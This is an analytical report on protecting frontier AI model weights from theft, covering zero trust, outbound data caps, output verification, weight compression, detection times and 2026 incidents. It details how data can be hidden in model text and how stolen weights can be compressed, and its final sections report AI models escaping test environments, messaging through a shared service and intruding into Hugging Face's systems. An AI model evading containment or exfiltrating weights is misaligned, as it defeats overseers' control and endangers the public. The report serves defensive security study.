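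These cases are weaker evidence than they first appear. The CIA shared the breached system with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and used it to analyse public information. A source told Starks that the exposure was limited and that the hackers had not reached classified networks, although The Jerusalem Post's headline described the CIA and FBI systems as classified. Ben Bernstein of the security firm Huntress pointed out that such systems are hard to protect because they must stay open to the internet to work. If the source is right, the episode also supports prevention, because the attackers did not reach the networks that the government isolates most strictly.

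Artex's method also supports prevention, because it typically bombards its targets with attacks on known flaws they haven't patched. The breaches are good evidence that an important organisation can leave such flaws unpatched, but they don't show that an intruder would have got in if the flaws had been patched. An AI developer's customer service and office systems are, or should be, more like the breached CIA system than its weight store is. Assume breach is the safer basis for designing those exposed systems, and the developer then has to make sure that none of them gives access to the weights.

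### What zero trust programmes have achieved

The US government has spent years moving its agencies to zero trust, and its records are the best available evidence of how well such moves go. The Department of Defense's November 2022 strategy divided the work into 152 activities. The department's components must complete 91 of these, called the "target" level, by the end of September 2027. The other 61 are classed as "advanced".

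The Navy's cloud office system, Flank Speed, met the target early. Microsoft, which supplies the underlying software, announced in November 2024 that the department's assessments had found all 91 target activities and 60 of the 61 advanced ones in place. This shows that a large organisation can build most of the architecture, at least on a modern cloud service from a single supplier. An AI developer's research cluster, with its experimental code and specialised hardware, may be much harder to convert.

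The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found slower progress at the Secret Service. In its November 2022 review of a plan with four milestones, GAO concluded that the agency had made progress but had more to do. For example, the agency had not yet moved its public-facing systems to the newer internet protocol that federal policy required.

These numbers measure how much of the plan an agency has carried out, but an agency could complete 151 activities and still lose its most important file through the one it missed. Someone deciding which security work to fund would want to know how much less often attackers succeed against zero trust networks, which these numbers don't measure.

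Real attacks offer some evidence too, though it is less clear-cut. In intrusions that the FBI examined, Artex catalogued more than 110,000 accounts, machines and other entries in victims' directories. Todd reports that it then tried to move to the servers that control logins across a network, but security software on those servers blocked it, so the inner controls held against attackers who were already inside. However, Artex had also checked which machines lacked a particular security product, so such software protects a network only if the defender installs it nearly everywhere.

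### The identity system becomes the target

A company that adopts zero trust no longer trusts its network, but it still has to trust the system that checks identities and issues permissions. An attacker who controls that system can pass every check.

In 2023, a Chinese hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used forged login tokens to break into email accounts. When someone logs in to a cloud service, the identity system issues a token, a small piece of data with a cryptographic signature. Other services accept the token if the signature is valid and don't ask for the password again. Storm-0558 had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys, so it could make its own tokens. The key was for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let the forged tokens open business and government mailboxes as well.

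The group got into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigates major incidents, reported in 2024 that Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key. Strong passwords and login keys could not have protected the victims, because a forged token lets an attacker skip the login.

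The SolarWinds hackers also targeted identity systems. In some cases they got around multi-factor login by exploiting a weakness in Microsoft's Active Directory, which many organisations use to manage accounts, according to Nextgov's *NSA Pushes Zero Trust Principles to Help Prevent Sophisticated Hacks* (2021). Rose and colleagues had warned of this danger in 2020, writing that a compromised policy administrator could approve access that the rules forbid. They recommended logging and auditing every change to the system's settings.

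Supporters can point out that logging exposed the hacking group Storm-0558. The State Department had detailed records of who opened which mailbox, and an alert its staff had written flagged the unusual access. Assume breach worked as intended, but the group had already been reading email for weeks. The department could still stop further losses, whereas a developer that noticed an intrusion this late might already have lost the whole model.

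It is better not to rely on identity alone. A developer could keep its signing keys in hardware that never releases them, require a second person's approval through a separate system, and put a physical limit on data leaving the weight store that applies no matter who appears to be asking. A forged token would then open the gateway but would not be enough to extract the weights quickly. These measures add cost and complexity, though, and each added system needs its own protection.

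AI agents make the problem worse. Rose and colleagues called it an open question how software agents should prove their identity to the systems that manage access. They warned that an agent might need only a simple key where a human administrator would need several proofs of identity, and that an attacker might trick an agent into granting access. This was a minor concern for most organisations in 2020, but agents that now write code and run experiments at a frontier developer may hold more permissions than many employees.

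### Assume breach as an excuse for weak basics

A company that expects attackers to get in may feel less urgency about fixing the holes they use. According to the FBI's alert on Artex, attackers got in through interfaces that required no login, administrator passwords written into web pages, and leaked settings for remote access. They also looked for neglected systems such as supplier portals and old services. Fixing these problems doesn't require a new architecture, and a company can easily overlook them while its best engineers redesign its access rules.

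The official guidance does not support such neglect. Rose and colleagues say zero trust works only alongside comprehensive security practices, and that an organisation needs reliable records of its users before adopting it. The NSA adds that a careless transition can weaken security while it is under way. It also expects administrators to tire of refusing requests by default and always acting as if a breach were under way, and says the benefits fade once they do.

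Assuming breach doesn't excuse weak basic security, but a badly run programme may still lead to it. A commentator told Computer Weekly that identity programmes that cannot monitor what users do inside applications "often become more performative than effective". A developer can guard against this by testing whether someone with a stolen account can reach the weights, instead of counting the security products it has installed.

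### How much of zero trust is prevention

Advocates of prevention-first can also argue that much of zero trust is prevention. Rose and colleagues describe its central goal as preventing unauthorised access to data and services. The login key, the device check and the narrow permission in the researcher's example all work before the thief reaches the weights. If they count as prevention, a good part of the case for assume breach is a case for building barriers in a better place.

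Supporters can accept this and still defend the doctrine, because assuming a breach changes which barriers a developer builds. If an intruder may already control an employee's laptop, strict access rules where the weights are stored help much more than a stronger firewall. The assumption also leads developers to spend on measures they might skip if they focused only on barriers, such as logging approved requests as well as refused ones and searching for intruders when no alarm has sounded.

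The two approaches are most alike in how they would protect the weights themselves. Rose and colleagues mention cutting a resource off from the network and allowing access only from a connected terminal, but consider this disproportionate in most cases because it could stop people from doing their work. Frontier weights may be an exception. A developer could use ordinary zero trust for its office systems and something close to the SL5 design for its most dangerous models.

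Even then, some people and programs need permission to move the weights, since a developer has to copy a model to the servers that run it. An attacker who takes over one of their accounts passes every identity check, so the remaining defense is to limit how much data can leave and how fast.

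## Limits on outbound data

A cap on outgoing data fits both doctrines. Developers who assume a breach could adopt it because it works even when an attacker can already read the weights, and those who put prevention first because it prevents the weights from being stolen.

Nobody can steal more data over a network than the network lets out. If 10 GB leaves a data centre in a day, a thief can take at most 10 GB that day, even with full control of the machines inside. This helps protect only very large files, such as model weights, because a password or a customer list is small enough to fit within ordinary traffic.

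Ryan Greenblatt worked out the idea in detail in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* in February 2024. Greenblatt, who disclaimed expertise in security, saw about a 25 percent chance that upload limits could cheaply guarantee that nobody takes the weights without getting past the building's physical security, and about a 60 percent chance that serious work on them would be useful even without a guarantee.

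### How long a transfer takes

A simple formula gives the delay that a cap imposes:

transfer time = weight size ÷ (compression factor × outbound rate available to the thief)

The compression factor is how many times smaller the thief can make the file before sending it. The available rate is usually lower than the cap because answers sent to customers use the same connection.

If the weights take up 1 TB, a thief who can send 1 TB a day can steal them in one day. Limiting outbound data to 5 GB a day would stretch the theft to 200 days, but a thief who first compressed the weights 16-fold would need only 12.5. These inputs are illustrative, since developers keep their real figures private.

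According to Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, the value of delaying a theft depends on which of three regimes the delay falls into. A fast theft finishes before people can react, for example because 10,000 compromised servers each send out a ten-thousandth of the weights. An intermediate theft takes days or weeks, which gives a security team a chance to intervene. A slow theft takes months or years, and the model may be outdated by the time the thief has all the weights.

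Whether a transfer counts as intermediate or slow depends on the model. AISI puts the lead of frontier models over openly published ones at four to six months, so a 200-day transfer would outlast it. But a state that is far behind might still want an older model that can automate AI research.

The lowest cap a developer can set depends on how much data it has to send to customers. The 2026 blog post *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, by one of the researchers behind a paper on text compression, roughly estimates that OpenAI outputs about 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model is about 1 TB. A cap that just fits that traffic would therefore delay a thief by one day. However, the calculation counts a trillion tokens at two bytes each as 500 GB, when they come to 2 TB. Correcting this raises the output to about 4 TB a day, enough to carry the model out in six hours. A commenter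 on the post estimated 1 to 10 TB of output a day for each data centre, and 1 to 10 TB for the weights.

By all of these outsiders' guesses, a large public service sends out text roughly equal in size to a model's weights every day. In 2024, Greenblatt had hoped for a far lower ratio of output to model size. It seemed plausible then that a developer's best model would write about as many tokens in its lifetime as it has parameters. That may still hold for a model that few people use, but Greenblatt expected a higher ratio for the cheaper models that handle most of the traffic.

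One day is a pessimistic estimate in one respect, because a thief who used the entire connection would cut off every customer, and somebody would notice. A thief who can take only a tenth of the traffic needs ten days. But a cap has to leave room for busy hours. If peak demand is three times the average, a connection just wide enough for the peak can carry 3 TB over a full day, and a thief could take 1 TB in eight hours. Developers can prevent this with a counter that permits short bursts but enforces a fixed daily total.

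### Checking that outgoing text is genuine

A developer can also limit how much of the outgoing traffic a thief can use by checking whether text carries hidden data. Karvonen (2024) proposed using a language model to flag improbable text in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*. If only 1 GB a day could leave unfiltered, sending out 2 TB of weights by that route would take 2,000 days. But a careful thief can hide data in text that reads normally, so Karvonen, Rinberg and their co-authors designed a stricter test.

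The test relies on how language models produce text. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the same model, prompt and seed can repeat the process and should get almost the same text. A thief who alters an answer to carry data has to use tokens that the normal process would not have picked.

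In the design by Rinberg and colleagues, the server that passes answers to customers logs every prompt, answer and seed. A separate verification server, with a trusted copy of the model, checks a random sample of these records. It can read the whole text in a single pass and work out which token the seed should have produced at each position, which uses the hardware three to five times more efficiently than writing the answer again. If the text doesn't match those tokens, the security team investigates. A more cautious developer could hold back each answer until it passes the check.

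Honest runs don't match perfectly, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on what else they are processing. The verification server therefore scores how likely an honest run was to produce each token and accepts tokens that score above a threshold. In the experiments, the rounding differences could change the choice of token at only about 2 percent of positions.

This lets developers calculate the most data a thief could hide without guessing the thief's method. The thief can hide nothing in a token if the server would accept only that token, and one bit if it would accept either of two. With no checking, each token could carry about 16 bits.

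Rinberg and colleagues tested the design on four open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. They used 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a thief who wanted to avoid detection could use less than 0.5 percent of the text's capacity to carry information, which slows a theft at least 200-fold. The 5 GB a day in the example comes from applying this 0.5 percent limit to 1 TB.

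The paper gives two different values for the false-positive rate, the share of honest tokens that the check wrongly flags. The abstract puts it below 10⁻², or 1 percent, but the list of contributions puts it at 10⁻² percent, a hundred times lower. At 1 percent, a 500-token answer would contain five false alarms on average, while at 0.01 percent only about one such answer in twenty would contain any. A security team might cope with the lower rate, but at the higher rate it would need to pool results across many answers for the check to be useful.

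The other inconsistency is in the daily traffic behind the 200-day estimate, given as 1,000 Gb in one place and 1 TB in another. "Gb" normally means gigabits, and 1,000 gigabits is 125 GB. At that rate, sending out a 1 TB model would take eight days even without any checking. Only 1 TB a day fits the paper's starting point of about one day.

The developer doesn't have to check every message. If 1 percent of messages carry stolen data, a random sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them. But the thief must not be able to choose the seeds, tamper with the logs, or predict which messages the server will check. An attacker who has taken over the main servers may also be able to reach the verification server. Rinberg and colleagues suggest isolating it, which is practical because it has to send out little more than its verdicts. They also assume that the thief can't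 signal in other ways, such as through the timing of messages.

It is also uncertain how well the results carry over to frontier services. The tested models were small by current standards. Many services also speed up generation by having a smaller model draft the text, which could, depending on the method, widen the range of tokens the check has to accept. Rinberg and colleagues present the design as a way to get from SL3 to SL4 and a basis for SL5, and say it can't protect weights on its own.

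### Compressing the weights

The 200-day figure applies only if the thief sends the file at full size. Developers already compress models to a half or a quarter of their size to run them more cheaply, but they can't go much further without making the model slow or unreliable. A thief can accept heavier compression because the file doesn't need to work well straight away. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) measures how much further a thief could compress the file.

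The paper's best result was with Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model. Compression cut the storage for each weight from 16 bits to 1.15, and the restored model scored 54.9 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, down from 56.5. The paper calls this 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to 14.

The larger Qwen2-7B did much worse, with its score dropping from 70.5 percent to 48.5 at about 1.5 bits per weight, roughly an 11-fold reduction. Brown and colleagues put far less work into restoring this model, so the drop doesn't show that larger models are harder to compress. They suspect that larger models are easier to compress, and suggest that Llama-3-70B might shrink 160-fold. But for that model they measured only how closely the restored numbers matched the originals, not whether it could still answer questions.

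Compressing the weights 16-fold moves the example from the slow regime to the intermediate one. A developer that expected the model to be outdated before a thief could finish copying it would instead have 12.5 days to find the intruder, or 30 hours if 160-fold compression worked.

The compression factor also depends on how many bits the developer uses to store each weight. A 16-fold reduction starts from 16 bits per weight. If the 1 TB file already uses 4 bits per weight, cutting that to 1.15 makes the file only about 3.5 times smaller, and the 200-day transfer still takes about eight weeks. Applying the full factor of 16 to an already compressed file would overestimate the danger.

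Compression speeds up the theft, which also raises the thief's chance of going unnoticed. In one of Brown and colleagues' scenarios, where a service sends out only text, 32-fold compression shortens the theft from about 6,000 days to 188. They assume that defenders have a 0.1 percent chance of noticing on any given day, which is a guess rather than a measured rate. On that assumption, compression raises the thief's chance of finishing undetected from about 0.2 percent to 83 percent.

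Developers can't do much to make weights harder to compress. When Brown and colleagues trained a model specifically for this, it became only 3 to 10 percent harder to compress, which would add about a day at most to the 12.5 days. They also tested an idea Greenblatt had mentioned, regularly rearranging the weights so that pieces taken on different days don't fit together. A thief could easily undo this for a single layer, but doing so for a whole model looked much harder.

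### Compressing the text

Defenders can use compression too. The cap on outbound data has to leave room for legitimate answers, so a developer that compresses those answers can lower the cap. Text compresses well because much of it is predictable.

In the scheme from the Redwood Research post, the strong model runs in an inner data centre behind the cap. The developer places a copy of a weaker model, one whose loss it could accept, on each side of the cap. As the strong model writes, the inner copy of the weak model predicts each next token. A token that it predicted confidently takes almost no data to send, and only surprising tokens take much. The outer copy makes the same predictions, so it can rebuild the exact answer for the customer.

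In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) measured how far real chatbot conversations could be compressed. With Mistral-7B, a small open model, as the predictor, the text shrank to 18 percent of its original size. Versions of the model adapted to particular topics, such as code or fiction, reduced it to 9 percent, or 10 percent when software had to guess the topic from the customer's prompt. The standard compression program gzip reduced it to only 77 percent. A service that sends out 1 TB a day could therefore lower its daily cap to about 100 GB, and a 1 TB theft would take at least ten days instead of one.

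A developer can reduce outbound data further if customers don't need the original wording. When the model first rewrote its answers as briefly as possible, maths and coding answers shrank to between 3 and 4 percent of their original size. The blog post gives a 20-day delay for this method, although the measured ratios would give 25 days or more.

The most extreme method sends only ten bits per problem. A small model outside the cap drafts an answer and writes ten yes-or-no questions about it, the strong model inside answers them, and the small model revises its draft. Rinberg and colleagues tested this on problems that the small model had failed and the strong one could solve. After the exchange, the small model solved 23 to 72 percent of these problems on easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones.

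These numbers overstate how well the method works. The strong model had access to the correct solution when it replied, and on the easier tests the small model did nearly as well when it answered its own questions. According to the blog post, the delay would be 250 days if the method worked every time, but the method isn't ready for production.

For now, a developer can rely only on lossless compression of outbound text, which helps the developer about as much as compressing the weights helps a thief. If the developer compresses the text and caps outbound data at 100 GB a day, and the thief compresses the weights 16-fold, the theft takes 15 hours. If neither side used compression, it would take a day.

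Text compression also doesn't multiply the benefit of verification. Verification limits how much a thief can hide in each token, and compressing an answer doesn't change how many tokens the customer receives. If a developer does both, stealing the weights at full file size still takes about 200 days, not 2,000. The lower cap is more useful as a fallback, because it still limits the theft to 100 GB a day if the thief defeats the verification server and can send anything.

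### Software limits and hardware caps

At least one frontier developer already limits outbound data. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" for the computing environments that hold its weights. These controls slow outgoing traffic, and security systems can block the traffic if unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until it would be very difficult for a thief to finish copying the weights before someone noticed, even after compromising much of the company's other infrastructure.

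The announcement gave no figures. It also mentioned no special hardware, so software presumably enforces these limits. Anthropic aimed its new security measures mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. It also reported that to introduce the limits, its staff had to find out how data was leaving its internal systems, which improved detection and response.

A developer can add software limits to the equipment it already has and raise them when demand grows. An intruder may be able to raise them too, by taking over the machines that enforce them or the account of someone who manages those machines. If the limit is high enough for an intruder to take the weights out in a day or two, its value also depends on someone responding quickly to the alarm.

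Thiergart and colleagues ask for monitoring, but they intend the hardware limit on data leaving each Weight Enclave to work even if nobody notices a theft. An intruder who controls every computer inside still can't exceed the limit, which could be very low. Five gigabytes a day averages about 460 kilobits per second, roughly a twenty-thousandth of the capacity of a ten-gigabit link.

A device that caps outbound data can be simple enough to inspect thoroughly. It only has to count the data, whereas staff who try to recognise malicious traffic face an opponent who keeps changing it. According to the blog post on text compression, the counting should take fewer than 200 lines of code, or the developer could use a wire that can't carry more than the cap allows. Greenblatt suggested attaching several independent meters to the cable, some of them made by unusual manufacturing processes, so that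 a hidden flaw in one meter would not be enough to conceal a theft.

The SL5 draft doesn't set a numerical limit. Developers would choose one to suit the size of the model and the attackers they expect. The approach assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Thiergart and colleagues say that developers need other controls where this isn't true, and they suggest several ways to keep the outputs small. Systems that need a lot of data can run inside the enclave. The developer can remove the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or send out a summary of results instead of the raw data. A model could also send out only the plan for an experiment, which less capable models outside would carry out.

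These measures suit a model that does research inside the company much better than one that serves the public. A few hundred researchers reading summaries need very little bandwidth, so a developer could cap such a model at a few gigabytes a day without much disruption. A chatbot with a hundred million users must send terabytes. For a public service, a hardware cap is still useful as a backstop, but by itself it may only delay a thief by hours or days, so the developer also needs verification and monitoring.

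### What caps miss

A cap on outbound data doesn't stop someone from walking out with a storage drive or an armed group from taking the servers, so a developer that installs one still needs to secure its buildings. Greenblatt counted forcing thieves to enter the building as progress, because it is riskier for them than working from abroad.

A cap also has to cover every copy of the weights. Developers keep copies on training clusters, on fine-tuning systems, and in backups, and any of these may have a faster connection than the servers that answer customers. Encrypted backups need particular care because a thief who already has the encrypted file only needs to steal the key, which is a few dozen bytes long and fits under any cap.

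Legitimate transfers cause a similar problem. A developer has to move a new model from where it was trained to the data centres that run it, and a low cap would make this take months. A thief could exploit any exception for such transfers. If the developer ships the weights on encrypted physical media, as in the SL5 draft, it has to protect the drive in transit and the encryption key instead.

Some thefts don't involve the weights. Distillation, or training an imitation on the model's answers, passes verification because the answers are genuine, and it stays within the volume the cap allows for customers. The developer needs other defences against it, such as limits on how much each customer can ask. The research ideas that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied take up even less data, so no cap can stop their theft.

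An intruder may also leave the weights in place and use the model on the developer's own servers, with no one monitoring the requests. Greenblatt thought this considerably less harmful than losing the weights, because the misuse ends when the developer finds the intruder, but it could still cause serious damage.

Limits on outbound data do little to protect small files. Some companies run an openly published model with a private add-on that adapts it to their work, and the add-on may be only 100 MB. By the blog post's calculation, if the company's normal traffic is 1 GB a day, an attacker could send out the add-on in 2.4 hours.

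The opposite problem affects products that send out a lot of data. Brown and colleagues estimated the daily output per user for four kinds of service with about 100 million daily users. They assumed a thief could use up to 0.02 percent of the total. The table applies the formula to their example of a 3.6 TB model, at full size and after 32-fold compression.

| What the service sends | Data per user per day | Data available to the thief per day | Time at full size | Time after 32-fold compression |
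|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 30 KB | 0.6 GB | 16 years | 188 days |
| Text and images | 1.5 MB | 31 GB | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, images and voice | 30 MB | 607 GB | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| Text, images, voice and video | 1.2 GB | 23 TB | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The inputs are order-of-magnitude guesses, and 32-fold compression goes beyond what worked well in the experiments, but the differences between the rows are too large to dismiss. Adding one image and half an hour of speech per user each day makes the theft about a thousand times faster, a larger effect than any of the compression results.

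Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the systems that produce sound and pictures. The language model would send a short description across a tightly capped connection, and a different model on the other side would turn it into an image or a voice. This protects only the language model, and it may not work for products in which a single model produces text, speech and pictures. A developer that can't separate these functions has to set the cap so high that a security team might have only hours, or even minutes, to notice and stop a theft.

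## Would an intrusion be noticed before the weights were gone?

Detection prevents a theft only if the developer can react before the thief finishes copying. Counting from the moment the thief gets in, the condition is:

time to notice + time to respond < time to reach the weights + time to send them out

Barriers inside the network and caps on outbound data lengthen the time a thief needs to steal the weights, while monitoring and rehearsal shorten the time defenders need to detect and stop the theft. Suppose a thief needs ten days to find the weights and two more to send them. If the security team notices at the end of day eleven and takes two days to understand the alarm and cut the connection, it is a day too late. If the team had cut the connection immediately, the thief would have left with half the file. Half a model is probably of little use, though the thief might come back for the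 rest.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

The best-known figures on dwell time come from Mandiant, a security firm that Google owns. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the targeted attacks the firm investigated in 2025. The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Espionage cases had a median of 122 days, as did cases involving North Korean IT workers, who get themselves hired by foreign companies. Mandiant gives no separate median for criminals, but they probably lower the overall median, since many of them want to be paid quickly.

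Organisations detected 52 percent of the intrusions themselves, a median of nine days after they began. An outsider told them about another 34 percent, after a median of 25 days. They learned of the other 14 percent from the attacker. That share rose to 44 percent in ransomware cases, because an extortionist has to announce the intrusion to collect a ransom. Someone stealing weights for a state would keep quiet, so figures that include ransomware overstate how well organisations would detect such a thief.

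These dwell times give rough odds of discovery. If the chance of discovery is the same every day, a median of 122 days implies a chance of about 0.6 percent a day. The table applies this method to three transfer times for a 1 TB model. The transfer takes one day if nobody checks the outgoing text. If the developer checks it, the transfer takes 12.5 days when the thief compresses the weights 16-fold and 200 days without compression. The table assumes that the thief starts sending on the first day and that the developer responds instantly.

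| Dwell time | Chance of finishing a 1-day transfer | Chance of finishing a 12.5-day transfer | Chance of finishing a 200-day transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days (median, all cases) | 95% | 54% | Under 1% |
| 122 days (median, espionage) | 99% | 93% | 32% |
| 393 days (average, BRICKSTORM) | Over 99% | 97% | 60% |

The top row overstates the chance of catching a long transfer because it combines criminals whom defenders find within days with spies who stay for months. The espionage row is more relevant to weights. To have a 90 percent chance of catching a 12.5-day transfer, a developer would need about a 17 percent chance of discovering the intrusion each day, roughly thirty times what the espionage cases imply.

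Barriers inside the network improve the odds of detection even if the thief eventually gets past all of them. If they add 60 days before the thief reaches the weights, the chance of completing the 12.5-day transfer undetected falls from 93 percent to 66 percent. A developer can also watch a handful of weight servers far more closely than an ordinary company watches its whole network, so its daily chance of discovering an intrusion could be much higher than Mandiant's cases suggest, though no public data show how much higher.

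BRICKSTORM, in the last row, is a backdoor that gives intruders lasting access to network appliances and similar equipment. Its 393 days is an average, so a few very long cases may have raised it. Most companies rely on security software that runs on each laptop and server, but it can't run on these appliances or on many virtualisation hosts, the machines that run other servers as software. Mandiant found that intruders who control a host can copy a server's virtual disk without logging in to the server. If a developer kept weights on such a server, the copying might not trigger an alarm installed inside it.

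Long intrusions can also outlast the logs needed to investigate them. Kutscher (2026) points out in *M-Trends 2026* that many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so they can't tell how an intruder got in more than a year earlier. An AI developer in that position might find and remove the backdoor but still not know whether the intruder had taken the weights. Keeping logs for longer is a cheap fix, provided the developer stores them where the intruder can't erase them.

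### Intrusions that nobody finds

Mandiant can measure dwell time only for intrusions that somebody discovered. Suppose a third of espionage intrusions are never discovered, and the rest have a median dwell time of 122 days. Defenders would then find only a third of all intrusions within 122 days, not half. Nobody knows what share actually goes undiscovered. The figures are also biased in the other direction, because a company that catches an intruder within an hour has little reason to hire Mandiant, so some of the fastest detections are never counted.

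An exercise avoids the first problem because the attackers know when they got in. In early 2023 the US agency CISA ran one called SILENTSHIELD against an unnamed civilian federal agency, and it published the results in July 2024. CISA's red team, security staff who play the attackers, imitated a hostile state and did not warn the agency's defenders. The team entered one part of the network through a server with a known flaw and another part by phishing. It then found unsecured administrator passwords, took over the agency's Windows network and reached other agencies connected to it.

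In a red-team exercise at a government agency, the defenders noticed nothing for about five months. They learned of the intrusion only when the red team began working with them in the second phase, so a real intruder could have stayed longer. CISA found that the agency collected and analysed its logs poorly and looked mainly for known attack methods. Bureaucracy and scattered teams also hindered the defenders. After the red team told a few trusted officials about the first server it had breached, the agency still took more than two weeks to patch it.

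This was a single agency, and a frontier developer presumably has better tools and more specialists. But better tools don't automatically fix ordinary failures like these. If an AI company left an administrator password in a shared folder, an intruder could log in with it there too and would look like an administrator.

### How fast AI-assisted intruders move

Spies often stay in a network because they want to keep reading new email. Someone who wants one set of weights can leave after copying it, so long dwell times aren't evidence that a thief needs that long.

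Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how quickly some attackers now work. It covers operations that used Claude models and that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, criminals who had stolen one developer's login token controlled the victim's whole cloud environment about three hours later. In another, they went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. An affiliate of the same criminal collective used AI agents for nearly all the work of extracting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours.

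The criminals also took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, roughly as much data as the example model, which shows that a thief can move that much out of a company that isn't prepared to stop it. They might not have been able to take frontier weights, which should be much harder to reach than a customer database. Anthropic chose these cases because they were the most notable it had found, so they are weak evidence about the typical attack.

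A human response can easily take three hours. An alert might wait an hour in a queue, an analyst might need another hour to confirm it, and finding someone with the authority to disconnect a production service might take a third hour. By then the intruder controls the cloud environment and, over an unrestricted ten-gigabit link, can send out a terabyte in another thirteen minutes.

Defenders also have less time now to act on early warnings. Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then hand their access to a second group that does the damage. Mandiant found that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The firm therefore wants security teams to treat routine malware alerts as urgent, which is realistic only for teams that can keep up with their alerts.

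Developers need detection even if they patch quickly. Kutscher estimates that attackers, on average, began exploiting newly found vulnerabilities seven days before a patch came out. During that week, a developer that runs the software has no patch to install, but it can isolate the software or watch for signs of an intruder.

AI also weakens detection that relies on recognising known malware. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation whose AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware. When one did, the agents rewrote the malware and retested it until nothing flagged it. Anthropic's attribution fits public reporting that ties the operation to Midnight Blizzard, the group behind the SolarWinds campaign. A separate Chinese-speaking group used Claude to search for flaws in a major product for detecting intrusions, and found several previously unknown ones.

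A developer should worry most about an attacker who spends months quietly reaching an account that can read the weights, as a spy might, and then sends them out over a weekend with the speed of a criminal. The developer would have little to notice during those months, and the transfer might be over before anyone had read the alert.

### Automatic cut-offs

If people are too slow, software can cut the connection first and a person can review it afterwards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar system, which the company built after its models broke into real systems during security tests. A classifier watches for a model that tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

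Anthropic built the classifier to contain its own models, and it would not catch a human intruder on an office laptop. But a developer could apply the same order of events at the weight store. If an account that normally loads the model onto servers starts sending data somewhere new, the system could suspend the account within a second, and staff could investigate afterward. The condition would then depend mainly on the time to notice, since responding would take almost no time.

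False alarms limit where developers can use automatic cut-offs. If a system wrongly blocked one connection in 100,000, it would interrupt legitimate work ten times a day on a company network with a million daily connections, and staff would soon ask for exceptions. At a weight store with a thousand daily connections, it would do so about once every hundred days. An hour's interruption every few months is acceptable when it protects a file that the developer can't get back. Automatic cut-offs therefore suit the simplified systems that prevention advocates want, but are hard to use on the sprawling networks where most intrusions start.

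Automation can also speed up the investigation. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion into the company's systems that July. Language models sorted its security alerts, and the company credits them with revealing the attack. Its staff then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. They had first tried commercial models, but safeguards blocked the requests because the material contained real attack commands, so they switched to an openly published model on their own servers. A developer that hasn't prepared such a model could lose hours during an attack.

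Monitoring also has to cover the right places. In April 2026, Anthropic began expanding monitoring on its own servers to catch unexpected behaviour as it happened. But the company acknowledges that this work left out evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It watched some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, when a review could help explain a theft but would be too late to stop it.

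### Two incidents at AI companies in 2026

The first incident shows how much longer it can take to notice an intrusion than to respond to it. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that people were using its models without permission. The company confirmed that a few contractors at firms that label data for it had obtained an access key and were using models outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). One of the models was Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable, so this is probably the contractor incident that *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes.

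The route had been open for several weeks. Anthropic contained the misuse within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. Nobody took model weights or customer data, or got into the company's core networks. The contractors could use the models but not copy them, so the case doesn't show whether Anthropic would have noticed someone sending the weights out. But it shows that a fast response has limited value when the first warning comes from outside, because several weeks would have been long enough for a thief to finish the 12.5-day transfer before the response began.

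The Next Web also describes a longer gap in monitoring on the same contractor platforms. For eleven months, a setting meant only for internal use had turned off the filters against biological weapons work and the logging of whatever those filters flagged. Anthropic's later review found no clearly concerning misuse, but the company concluded that other problems of this kind that it didn't yet know about had become more likely. A developer can't assume that no one has broken in just because its monitoring system has raised no alerts.

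The second incident is the July intrusion at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out during internal security tests. Hugging Face was the first to recognise it as an intrusion. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the models entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and the company cut them off about two and a half days later, on 13 July. It made the intrusion public on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates OpenAI's decisive alert to 19 July, when its monitoring flagged unusual activity on its internal network. Investigators connected that activity to Hugging Face the next day.

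OpenAI had seen earlier signs without understanding them. In late May, one of its teams noticed models exchanging messages through a shared internal service and reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. A monitoring tool raised an alert about related activity on 27 June, but on-call staff let the evaluation continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The service failed under the load in early July. The security team rebuilt it and tightened access, but those in charge didn't know about the earlier observations or grasp what the messages meant. The models were back on the internet by 8 July.

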